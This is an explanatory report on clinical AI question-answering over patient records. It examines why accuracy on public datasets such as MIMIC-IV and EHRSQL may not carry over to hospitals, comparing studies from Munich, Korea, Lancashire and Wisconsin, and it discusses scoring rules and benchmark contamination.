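# Why benchmark accuracy on public clinical datasets may not predict how AI question-answering tools perform in hospitals

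## Patient-record question answering and the public datasets used to score it

Patient-record question answering is the use of software to answer a clinician's question from one patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital collection of tables, notes, reports and images about that patient. The software is now nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers mostly compare these tools by their scores on public benchmarks. A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions and reference answers about a shared dataset of real records, with names and other identifying details removed.

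A doctor on a ward might ask whether a patient's creatinine has risen since starting vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly, so a rise may be a reason to change the dose. To answer, a tool has to find when the patient received the first dose, which can be hours after a doctor ordered it. It then has to compare at least one baseline creatinine result from before that dose with every result since. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether a change from 1.0 to 1.1 counts as a rise. If the patient came from another hospital that had already given the first dose, the true start time may appear only in a transfer letter or may not be recorded at all.

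### Tables, schemas and two standards

Most of the data needed to answer this question is in database tables. Most record question-answering benchmarks draw on MIMIC, a family of public databases from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a schema, meaning the tables, their columns and the links between them, with 26 tables. The tables use separate identifiers for the patient, the hospital admission and the intensive care stay. Laboratory results are labelled with a numeric code instead of a name, and a separate dictionary table gives the code's meaning, so a query has to join the two tables to identify a row as a creatinine result. Other tables hold drug orders, bedside measurements and billing codes. Notes and imaging reports are free text.

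Database schemas can differ between hospitals and even within one. The Boston hospital used two bedside systems in its intensive care units during the years MIMIC-III covers, and they recorded fluid intake so differently that Johnson and colleagues kept a separate table for each.

Two standards reduce this variety. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is for exchanging records. An outside program requests information from the hospital's system, such as a patient's laboratory results, and receives it in a standard package called a resource. OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a common layout for research databases. Hospitals copy their data into the same tables and codes, so an analysis written at one site can run at another.

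### Four ways to get an answer

In text-to-SQL, a language model turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases, and the database runs it. For MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, a model might write this, with the patient's number in place of `:patient`:

```sql
SELECT l.charttime, l.valuenum
FROM labevents AS l
JOIN d_labitems AS d ON d.itemid = l.itemid
WHERE l.subject_id = :patient
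  AND d.label = 'Creatinine' AND d.fluid = 'Blood'
  AND l.charttime > (
    SELECT MIN(charttime) FROM emar
    WHERE subject_id = :patient
      AND medication = 'Vancomycin'
      AND event_txt = 'Administered')
ORDER BY l.charttime;
```

The inner query finds the first vancomycin dose in the medication administration record, and the outer query lists the creatinine results after it. The full query runs without an error and returns only real values, but it has two faults. It omits the baseline, so readers can't tell from the output whether creatinine rose. It also starts from the wrong dose if the patient received vancomycin during an earlier admission, perhaps three years ago.

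Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) splits the record into passages, ranks them by apparent relevance to the question, and gives only the top few to the language model. This can work very well if a kidney specialist has written that creatinine is up and vancomycin is the likely cause. It works less well on rows of laboratory values, because a search by meaning scores them all about the same. The model may never receive the row it needs, which here is the last creatinine value before the first vancomycin dose.

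Full-context input skips the search and gives the model as much of the whole record as its input limit allows. The baseline is then probably included, along with a lot of other data. A hospital admission in MIMIC-III has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, not counting notes. For a patient with many admissions, the developer has to choose what to cut, and an old baseline is an obvious candidate.

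An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as search or database queries and reading the results. Asked about the creatinine, it might look for vancomycin among the orders, check the administration record for the first dose, and pull the creatinine results. If it found none from before the dose, it might look for one in the previous admission. The other three methods can serve as its tools. The extra steps create more places for errors, and evaluators have been slow to examine them. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most scored the final result, but that studies checked much less consistently whether the agent chose the right tool or recovered from an error.

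### Where MIMIC and eICU come from

MIMIC is a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplies the records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation. The third database, described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), contains data collected by the eICU Program, a telehealth service that Philips sells to hospitals to support the care of critically ill patients. The detailed counts in the last row below come from *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, a study that used this database.

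| Dataset | Hospitals | Patients covered | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1 | Intensive care, aged 16 and over, plus newborns | 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults with 49,785 admissions; 7,870 newborns |
| MIMIC-IV (version 2.2) | 1 | Adults admitted to the emergency department or intensive care | 2008–2019 | 180,733 patients with 431,231 hospital admissions |
| eICU | 208 across the US | Adult intensive care | 2014–2015 | 139,367 patients with 200,859 unit stays |

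MIMIC-IV has since grown. *M3*, a 2026 paper on a tool for querying the database through conversation, reports about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations in the version 3 releases.

The patients in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV are mostly seriously ill. Adults in MIMIC-III had a median age of almost 66, and 11.5% died in the hospital. MIMIC-IV is broader, with in-hospital deaths at 2.1% across all its admissions, but it still includes only patients who came through the emergency department or intensive care. It has some results from outpatient clinics, but it leaves out patients who only visit a clinic, for example to manage diabetes.

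The datasets have gaps that a ward doctor would notice. MIMIC-III includes the progress notes that staff write during a stay, but the note module of MIMIC-IV has only radiology reports and discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end. MIMIC-IV's microbiology table gives the final result of each culture but omits the interim results that the laboratory sends to the ward during treatment. Anyone using MIMIC-IV to test a tool on the creatinine question as it stood on day three of the stay would have the numbers but little of what staff wrote that day.

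Johnson and colleagues de-identified MIMIC-IV under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. They replaced patient and admission numbers with random ones and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between events. They also ran two algorithms over the free text and replaced anything either one flagged as identifying with three underscores. In MIMIC-III, patients older than 89 appear to be over 300 because the team moved their birth dates to hide their true age. The eICU data also comply with Safe Harbor, according to *Link between the albumin-corrected anion gap and 28 day all‑cause mortality*, a sepsis study that used them.

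All three databases are on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Applicants take a course on protecting research participants and sign a data use agreement. Approval for MIMIC-III took at least a week. An outsider would face a much harder process to see a hospital's live records, if they could see them at all. The databases' relative ease of access largely explains why so many benchmarks use data from the same hospital.

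### How one benchmark item is built and scored

CLINSQL, a text-to-SQL benchmark on MIMIC-IV, shows the work that goes into an item. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, had expert annotators write 633 of them. An annotator took one of six scenario types, such as medication management, picked a representative patient from the database, and wrote a question that a physician might realistically ask about someone like that. One of the easy ones starts from a 64-year-old woman in the hospital and asks about women aged 59 to 69: what is the interquartile range, in days, of their single inpatient prescriptions for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug? (The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the values.)

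The annotator then identified the tables and columns that hold the answer and wrote a reference query. For this item, the query has to select women, reconstruct their ages from the shifted dates, find the amiodarone prescriptions, measure how long each lasted and calculate the quartiles of those durations. A second expert checked the question, the query, its output and the scoring guide, and could revise or reject the item. The team deleted the chosen patients from the database before testing any model.

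The simplest way to score an item like this is to run the model's query and the reference query and see whether the results match. The share that match is called execution accuracy. It is cheap and strict, and it can fail a query that answers the question sensibly in another form. Shen and colleagues wanted to allow for that, so each of their items has two checklists in the shape of a tree, one for the query and one for its output. A language model acting as judge marks every point at the tips of the tree 0 or 1. Some points are critical. If any critical point under a branch falls short of full marks, the whole branch scores 0. Otherwise the branch scores the weighted average of its other points:

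score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each s is a point's mark and each w is its weight, from 1 to 3. If a query passes a branch's critical points, earns the points of weight 3 and 2, and misses one of weight 1, it scores 5/6, or about 0.83, on that branch. If the missed point had been critical, the query would have scored 0. Another team could have chosen different points as critical.

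GPT-5-mini had the best overall score on the output checklist, at 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on the easy items and 67.2% on the hard ones. The makers of these 2025 models have since replaced them, and the gap between easy and hard items is of more lasting interest than the individual scores.

CLINSQL followed a few earlier datasets. For MIMICSQL (2020), software generated questions about MIMIC-III's tables and crowd workers filtered them. For EHRSQL (2022), researchers collected questions from hospital staff and wrote the matching SQL by hand. Shen and colleagues object that both sets lean toward single patients and simple statistics. That may be less of a defect for a doctor treating one patient, since the creatinine question is of that kind. *EHRNoteQA* (2024), by Kweon and colleagues, uses text instead of tables. It has 962 questions about MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and some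 questions require several summaries to answer. GPT-4 drafted the questions and three clinicians revised them. Kweon and colleagues compared language models' scores on the benchmark with clinicians' own grading of the models and found a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This was higher than the correlations for other benchmarks, but it measures agreement on the order of the models, not how often any of them is right. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 shifted to testing agents, often in simulated record systems. The evidence that Fan and colleagues collected up to July 2026 still came mainly from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels.

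### Chart questions in hospitals by late 2026

Hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than that evidence has grown. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% had generative AI built into their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. These figures cover every use, including drafting notes and messages, and question answering is a smaller and newer part of the total.

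Epic is the largest vendor of record systems, with 43.7% of the acute-care market. More than 300 healthcare organizations were using its AI summaries of patient charts by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). That number is a poor guide to how many clinicians ask questions about a chart, because a summary doesn't answer a question. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* reported that Epic also planned a conversational search during 2026 across notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. One of the company's sample questions, on how a patient's blood pressure is trending, is similar to the earlier one about creatinine. Some hospitals have built their own tools, such as Stanford's ChatEHR.

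On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a link between Epic records and ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version of its general-purpose chatbot for medical organizations, in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or whether medications have changed, and the answers refer back to the chart. OpenAI named UCSF Health in San Francisco as a pilot partner but did not say how many hospitals use the link.

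OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the plugin reads records through FHIR and cannot change them. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and can reach only the charts that account can open. The records available to the model also depend on which FHIR resources the hospital has approved and how it has configured Epic, so the same product can have access to different records at different hospitals.

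In tests OpenAI published, physicians judged 99.1% of responses safe, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the lowest figure was for medication history and safety review, the category nearest to the vancomycin question. It was 97.9% across 284 tasks, which means about six were not judged safe. These are the vendor's own figures, and a safe answer can still be incomplete. OpenAI also released accuracy ratings, all above 93%, but they concern public sources such as drug labels and medical papers, so they don't measure accuracy on patient charts.

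In November 2026, about 56 clinicians at four sites were piloting a version of ClinicalKey AI, from the scientific publisher Elsevier, that can read the patient's chart, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026). Elsevier's figure of 1,200 hospital sites is for the product as a whole. The tool received high usefulness ratings in almost 98% of about 1,500 evaluations, but nobody reported how often it had missed something in the record.

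### What a score is an average of

A benchmark score is an average that depends on the records, schema, questions and scoring rule used. Changing the mix of questions alone can change it substantially. On CLINSQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on easy questions and 67.2% on hard ones. With the same database, it would score about 82% on a test with four easy questions for every hard one, and about 71% if that ratio were reversed.

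When a hospital connects a tool to its own system, the records, schema, questions and scoring rule all change. The records are those of its own patients and include clinic visits and half-finished notes. The local team sets up the schema, which would differ from the public one even at Beth Israel Deaconess, because the MIMIC team used scripts to merge data from several of the hospital's systems into the tables that researchers download. Staff type their own questions, and one such as "what has changed since the last visit?" has no single value to match against a reference query. The scoring rule changes because the doctor who asked about creatinine has to decide on a dose, and a perfect list of results counted from the wrong start date will not help the doctor do that.

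## What happens when one system is scored on public and on hospital records

The most direct way to test whether a public score predicts performance in a hospital is to run one system, unchanged, on public records and on the hospital's own. The few teams that have done this found no consistent gap. Some systems did worse on the hospital's records, some did better, and some ranked differently against competing systems.

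### Myeloma patients in Munich and Boston

The most detailed comparison concerns multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat for years with one drug combination after another. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent and three simpler methods on records of patients at the Technical University of Munich's hospital. They then ran all four on records of myeloma patients in MIMIC-IV without adapting them.

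The questions came from 48 templates at three levels of difficulty. A Level 1 question needs one entry in the record, such as whether the patient is receiving the drug lenalidomide on a given date. A Level 2 question needs information from several dates or documents, such as the start date and dose of every cycle of the drug bortezomib. A Level 3 question requires the tool to apply a set of criteria, such as those for CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells.

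The team prepared five questions about each of 100 Munich patients. Two oncologists independently answered every question using the patient's chart, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. After the team dropped the questions that the experts could not answer from the record, 469 remained. For MIMIC-IV, the team took 20 patients and ended up with 89 questions.

All four methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that the hospital could run on its own hardware. Simple RAG searched the record once. Iterative RAG rewrote the question as several searches and repeated them until the model rated the retrieved information as sufficient. Full context filled the model's input with documents and laboratory values, newest first. The agent planned its steps, searched reports and laboratory values with separate tools, and followed written instructions for each type of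 question. The score is the share of answers that match the experts', with partial credit for incomplete lists.

| Method | Munich (469 questions) | MIMIC-IV (89 questions) | Change on MIMIC-IV, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 79.6% (76.4–82.8) | 84.9% (77.8–91.2) | +5.3 |
| Full context | 75.8% (72.3–79.3) | 74.1% (65.5–82.2) | −1.7 |
| Iterative RAG | 75.4% (71.9–78.6) | 77.9% (70.1–85.3) | +2.5 |
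| Simple RAG | 71.5% (67.8–75.1) | 79.2% (71.4–86.3) | +7.7 |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how much a score could vary with a different sample of questions. Three of the four methods scored higher on the public records, and the fourth, full context, scored slightly lower. Each method's two ranges overlap, so chance could account for any one of these differences.

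The MIMIC-IV patients also had shorter records, with a median of 29 documents over 3.3 years, against 50.5 documents over 5.5 years in Munich. In Munich, simple RAG scored 26.5 points lower on the longest tenth of records than on the shortest third. The drop was 19.6 points for full context, 16.9 for iterative RAG and 7.1 for the agent. These figures are rough because the longest tenth is only 10 patients with 47 questions, but simple RAG probably had the most to gain from MIMIC-IV's shorter records.

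But the MIMIC-IV patients had more laboratory values, a median of 3,411 each, compared with 1,414 for the Munich patients. This makes sense because the MIMIC-IV patients had been in an emergency department or intensive care. The full-context method loads those values along with the documents, so the extra values may have pushed older notes out of the input. That would explain why it was the only method to do worse on MIMIC-IV, though the study did not test this.

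A system could also get some of the MIMIC-IV questions right by finding nothing. The correct answer to 72.5% of the Level 1 questions was negative, such as no CAR-T therapy or no dialysis. For questions about treatments, the scoring rule also treated "not documented" as equivalent to "never administered" if the record had no sign of the treatment. A search that misses everything can therefore do quite well on these questions, but it would fail at a myeloma clinic where many patients have had the treatment in question.

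Question difficulty changed scores more than the change of hospital did. In Munich, the agent scored 86.1% at Level 1, 79.5% at Level 2 and 65.1% at Level 3. Its lead over full context grew from about 1 point to 3.9 to 9.4, though only the Level 3 lead was statistically clear. The other three methods scored between 48.9% and 55.7% at Level 3. Even in Munich, a doctor who mostly asks whether patients qualify for a treatment would therefore get much lower accuracy than the overall 79.6%.

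Moll and colleagues also looked at how serious the agent's mistakes were. The senior haematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from the reference in the worst of ten runs, which scored 77.8%. In 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the agent was right and the reference wrong. The haematologist counted 57 real errors, or 12.2% of all questions. The oncologists had disagreed with each other about as often, on 13.6%. But 33 of the agent's 57 errors could have changed a treatment decision, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists.

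Those 33 serious errors occurred at about the same rate at every level of difficulty, even though accuracy fell by 21 points. There were 14 among 200 Level 1 questions (7%), 12 among 179 at Level 2 (7%) and 7 among 90 at Level 3 (8%). The team graded severity only for Munich, so the agent's higher score on MIMIC-IV is no evidence that it made fewer serious errors there.

### Two models that tie on public data

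A comparison from South Korea found much larger differences, in both directions. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL*, introduced GATE, a text-to-SQL method that chooses between competing interpretations of a question by checking them against the database. They tested it on 100 questions from the public benchmark EHRSQL, which here uses MIMIC-IV, and on RealEHR, a closed set of 47 questions about a hospital's own data. Medical professionals prepared the hospital questions and answers.

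They ran GATE and three earlier methods with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba, and GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial one from OpenAI.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, EHRSQL | Qwen3-8B, RealEHR | GPT-5.4-mini, EHRSQL | GPT-5.4-mini, RealEHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 35.0% | 5.6% | 34.4% | 55.2% |
| ReFoRCE | 31.2% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 48.6% |
| ReAct | 30.2% | 1.7% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| ReDel | 26.4% | 2.5% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

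With GATE, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-8B are less than one question apart on EHRSQL. On the hospital's questions, GPT-5.4-mini got about 26 of 47 right on average, and Qwen3-8B got fewer than 3. Someone with only the public scores would have had no reason to pay for the commercial model, and might well have preferred the small one because it can run inside the hospital.

No standard discount can convert public scores into hospital scores for both models. With GATE, Qwen3-8B lost 29.4 points on hospital records, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 20.8. A buyer who took 30 points off every public score because of the Qwen3-8B result would expect GPT-5.4-mini to score only about 4% on hospital records. All four methods gained with GPT-5.4-mini and lost with Qwen3-8B, so GATE itself is not the cause of the opposite results.

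The hospital database has 29 tables with an average of 37.6 columns each, or about 1,090 columns in all, while the EHRSQL database has about 110. Some of the hospital questions also require medical knowledge that isn't in any table. For example, one question is which of a patient's drugs could have caused a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to dangerous rhythms. The database returns six drugs, and the model has to pick out azithromycin and clofazimine, the expected answer. A small model probably struggles with both the wide tables and the pharmacology. A test with narrow tables and questions that can be answered from the database alone would reveal little of either problem.

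### Language, scoring, patients and chance

In both comparisons, the language changes along with the hospital, and in the Korean one the scoring rule changes too. The apparent effect of moving to hospital records might therefore come from these other differences.

The most obvious problem with the Korean figures is that the two datasets were scored differently. Lee and colleagues used execution accuracy for EHRSQL. For RealEHR, they had a language model judge whether the answer matched the reference, and told it to accept synonyms, abbreviations and extra detail that was correct. The more lenient rule could explain why GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on the hospital's questions, but not why Qwen3-8B did so badly under the same judge.

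The strict rule might still obscure a difference between the models on EHRSQL if GPT-5.4-mini more often gave a sensible answer in a form that did not match. Also, 20 of the 100 EHRSQL questions have no answer in the database, so part of that score measures whether a model declines to answer them. Scoring both sets by both rules would show how much of the contrast comes from the scoring. Until then, comparing the two models on one dataset is much safer than comparing one model across both.

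The effect of language is harder to isolate. Staff wrote the RealEHR questions in Korean, and the tables mix Korean and English names, which may have hurt Qwen3-8B more. The Munich records were in German, and most methods did better on the English records in MIMIC-IV. The agent's builders had fitted it to German. They developed it on ten Munich patients, wrote instructions for German date formats and local abbreviations, and had it look for words such as *aktuell* ("current") to recognise certain questions. Without the written instructions, its Munich score at Level 3 dropped from 65.1% to 53.3%. Yet even the agent did better on the English records. Either the medical content of the instructions also helped there, or the MIMIC-IV questions were easy enough to make up for the instructions that didn't help.

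*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. A team of AI agents wrote SQL for MIMIC-IV and for the live records of Lancashire Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital group with data on more than two million patients. Both databases used the OMOP layout, the questions came from the same 56 templates, and both sets of answers were scored by execution accuracy. With the language, layout and scoring rule the same, the overall gap almost disappeared. The system scored 84.0% on 1,101 MIMIC-IV questions and 86.5% on 266 from Lancashire.

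The results for particular kinds of question were much less alike:

| Question about | MIMIC-IV | Lancashire |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 80.0% of 150 | 50.0% of 30 |
| One condition | 76.7% of 90 | 93.6% of 47 |
| Two conditions together | 94.7% of 95 | 78.3% of 23 |
| Two drugs together | 58.9% of 95 | 70.0% of 20 |

A 30-point drop on single drugs is more than chance would normally produce, even with only 30 questions. The totals are similar because gains in some categories offset losses in others, and because the mix of questions was different. With MIMIC-IV's mix of broad categories, the Lancashire total would have been about 89.5%. A pharmacist in Lancashire who trusted the 84.0% from MIMIC-IV would be badly misled about the system's accuracy on questions such as how many patients are taking dalteparin, a blood thinner.

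The test was also easier for the system than daily use would be. Moeller-Grell and colleagues adjusted their prompts on one question from each template beforehand. They filled the templates only with values known to be in each database, so no question used a drug name that the database lacked. The comparison left out some queries that timed out, and those may have been among the harder ones. Almost all the questions count patients across the database, whereas a ward doctor usually asks about one patient. The near-tie is good evidence that a shared layout and identical question templates remove much of the gap, but hospital staff won't use templates to write their questions.

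Patient mix can matter even between two hospitals in the same city. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models find evidence for a suspected diagnosis in a patient's notes. Radiologists rated the evidence found in notes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and in MIMIC-III, a public dataset from another Boston hospital. They rated 59.0% of the evidence from the better model, Mistral-Instruct, as useful on the Brigham notes and 47.7% on MIMIC-III. The other language model and an older search method also did better on the Brigham notes, by 6.9 and 5.3 points.

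The cases differed between the two sets of records, although the language and rating scale were the same. Four of the eight MIMIC-III cases concerned bleeding inside the skull. None of the eight hospital cases did, and they included a brain tumour and tissue damage from cancer treatment. The Mistral-Instruct figures also rest on only 44 pieces of evidence from MIMIC-III and 91 from the hospital, so chance could produce an 11-point difference. These models are now several generations old, but the result is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that private records always lower the score.

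Chance is unlikely to explain the largest result, the 49.6-point gap between the two models with GATE. Each of the 47 RealEHR questions is worth 2.1 points, so the gap is about 23 questions, too many for a different sample of 47 to plausibly close. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the differences among the four methods, which bear on whether a public benchmark can at least rank systems correctly.

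### Whether the order of systems carries over

A public score that is 10 points too high for every product can still show a hospital which one is best. There is some evidence that rankings carry over to hospital records. The agent came first on both the Munich and MIMIC-IV data, and GATE came first on both EHRSQL and RealEHR with both models. However, the researchers had built each of these winners themselves and had a strong incentive to make it work on their local data. A hospital that picks a winner from a public leaderboard usually can't count on the developers having the same incentive to make it work on the hospital's data.

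*EHRNoteQA* had a rank correlation of 0.78 with clinicians' grading of answers to questions that medical experts had asked about MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Those summaries come from the same Boston hospital as the benchmark's own, so the result shows that one test on that hospital's records can predict the ranking on another. It doesn't show whether the ranking would hold at a different hospital.

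The agent ranked first on both the Munich records and MIMIC-IV, but the other three systems finished in opposite orders. In Munich the order was full context, iterative RAG, then simple RAG, and on MIMIC-IV it was the reverse. Moll and colleagues write that MIMIC-IV preserved the ranking, but that is true only of the agent. In Munich, full context and iterative RAG were practically tied, while simple RAG trailed both by more than chance would explain.

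The new ranking on MIMIC-IV is uncertain because it is based on 89 questions. Still, simple RAG scored 4.3 points below full context in Munich and 5.1 points above it on MIMIC-IV, a change of 9.4 points. If results vary from patient to patient about as much in MIMIC-IV as in Munich, chance alone would usually change the gap by no more than about 6 points. This estimate is rough, and the gap between these two methods changed the most of several that could be compared, so the evidence is only suggestive.

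*Lessons Learned on Information Retrieval in Electronic Health Records* (Myers, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which studied only the search step, gives better evidence that a ranking can change. It compared seven embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages similar to a question. Each model searched MIMIC-III and private notes from the University of Wisconsin's hospital for passages that mentioned a patient's main diagnosis, antibiotics or surgical procedures. All the notes were in English, and the same scoring method was used for both sets, giving a higher score, up to 1, when relevant passages were nearer the top of the list.

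A small general-purpose model called BGE came first on both the public MIMIC-III notes and the Wisconsin hospital's notes. The runner-up on MIMIC-III, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for search, scored 0.422 there but 0.229 in Wisconsin, where it came sixth of seven. The ordinary Llama 3 model it was built from came fifth on MIMIC-III and second in Wisconsin. The adaptation therefore significantly improved results on the public notes but significantly worsened them on the hospital's. A developer choosing between the two Llama models on MIMIC-III alone would have picked the one that did worse at the hospital.

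Language and scoring can't explain that reversal. Chance can't be completely ruled out, because the statistical tests mainly reflect different wordings of the query, and the Wisconsin data covered only 10 hospital stays for each task. Changing the query from "primary diagnosis" to "patient's primary diagnosis" raised the ordinary Llama 3 model's score from 0.27 to 0.37 in one setup, and scores varied more with wording in Wisconsin than on MIMIC-III. Myers and colleagues also warn against comparing the absolute scores. For surgical procedures, 36.1% of the MIMIC-III passages were relevant, compared with only 10.6% of those in Wisconsin, so the task was easier for every model on the public data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less erratic.

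The ranking of iterative RAG and the agent can change even when the records stay the same. When Moll and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with Google's gemma-4-31B-it, iterative RAG scored 82.4% on the Munich questions and the agent scored 81.6%. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the agent led by more than 5 points. A public result that agents beat RAG may therefore depend on the model as much as on the method, so a hospital can't assume it still holds after a vendor switches models.

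In the Korean results, ReAct, a simple agent that writes a query, reads the result and tries again, was second on EHRSQL with GPT-5.4-mini and last on RealEHR. This is weak evidence of another reversal, because ReAct's score on the hospital questions had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs, and it finished only 1.9 points behind ReDel, a gap of less than one question. A hospital would need far more than 47 questions to distinguish ReAct from ReDel. The same 47 were plenty to distinguish GPT-5.4-mini from Qwen3-8B, which was not possible with 100 public questions.

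## Checking what a public score measured

Before running its own tests, a hospital can rule out some tools by checking what their published scores measured. The easiest thing to check is whether the benchmark used any patient records.

### Medical knowledge or record use

Many of the best-known medical AI scores come from questions that can be answered from general medical knowledge, without a patient's chart, such as whether vancomycin harms the kidneys. These questions don't test whether a tool can use a chart to determine, for example, whether a patient's creatinine has risen since the first dose.

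The most familiar test is MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search tool for doctors, announced that its model Darwin had scored 100% on it. Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, the first perfect score by any model according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the MedQA scores of three general-purpose models: 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest of these scores means about six wrong answers, so MedQA can hardly separate the leading models any more. OpenEvidence cautioned that such benchmarks test a model working alone, while doctors use these tools as an aid.

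Models can score much lower on real clinical text than on exam questions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks from 59 collections of notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, had scored 92 on licensing-exam questions but scored 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest score without solved examples in the prompt, at 44.8.

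The BRIDGE score averages different measures for different kinds of task, so it isn't a share of correct answers. The best result was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for sorting text into categories and only 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) misread the numbers when it credited both the 92 and the 44.8 to one model and concluded that the model had handled fewer than half of the tasks. Scores also rose when the prompt included five solved examples, with Gemini-1.5-Pro going from 43.8 to 55.5. Part of the gap therefore probably arose because prompts without examples didn't make clear what answers the graders wanted.

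Most specially trained medical models did no better on BRIDGE than comparable general-purpose models, and some did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on medical literature and exam-style questions instead of patient records. A medical model with an excellent exam score may be worse at reading notes than a general-purpose model the buyer is also considering.

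*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests of practice. The two ranges come from different tests and often different models, so the gap between them is not a measured drop in performance. The practice tests also vary widely. They include HealthBench, where models scored 60% on simulated conversations that contain no clinical notes, and MedAgentBench, where they scored almost 70% on tasks in a simulated record system. MedAgentBench is much more relevant to a hospital buying a tool that works with patient charts.

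A few sample questions from the vendor are usually enough to tell what a public score measured. If a doctor could answer them without opening a patient's chart, the score is not evidence that the tool can find information in a chart.

### Whether the model had seen the test

A test on real records can still overstate a model's ability if the database appeared in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the MIMIC-IV schema can write the vancomycin query, which uses the tables `labevents` and `d_labitems`, without looking at the database. In a hospital whose tables have other names, the model would first have to find the right ones, and the public score may not be evidence that it can.

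*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which an agent answers a simulated user's questions about MIMIC-IV and eICU data. In early trials, many models wrote queries from memory instead of exploring the database, so the team renamed the tables and columns. In MIMIC-IV, `labevents` became `labresults` and `d_labitems` became `labtesttypes`, so a query written from memory now produces an error. They changed eICU less. Four of its 11 tables kept their names, and many columns only gained an underscore, as when `labname` became `lab_name`, so a model could still guess some of the new column names.

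How much memorization inflates a score seems to depend on whether the model can look at the database. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on three general text-to-SQL benchmarks, not on hospital records. Without access to any schema, the model reproduced between 48% and 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark, so it had almost certainly trained on the answers. But when it could query the database through a tool, its accuracy held up after the team changed every name. It also answered 97.4% of 227 new questions correctly, about databases published after its training ended.

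The new questions may have been easier, so the 97.4% doesn't show that the older scores weren't inflated. The renaming result is better evidence, and it suggests that a strong agent can work without remembering the names. There is less reason for confidence in a tool that writes a single query from a single prompt. Memon and colleagues conclude that public scores obtained this way partly reflect recall. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) had already linked GPT-3.5's text-to-SQL performance to test material in its training data, and reported signs of the same effect in GPT-4.

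A vendor could run the same check on a chart tool by asking it identical questions about MIMIC-IV, once with the original names and once with EHR-ChatQA's new ones. A much lower score with the new names would mean the public score depended on names the hospital doesn't use.

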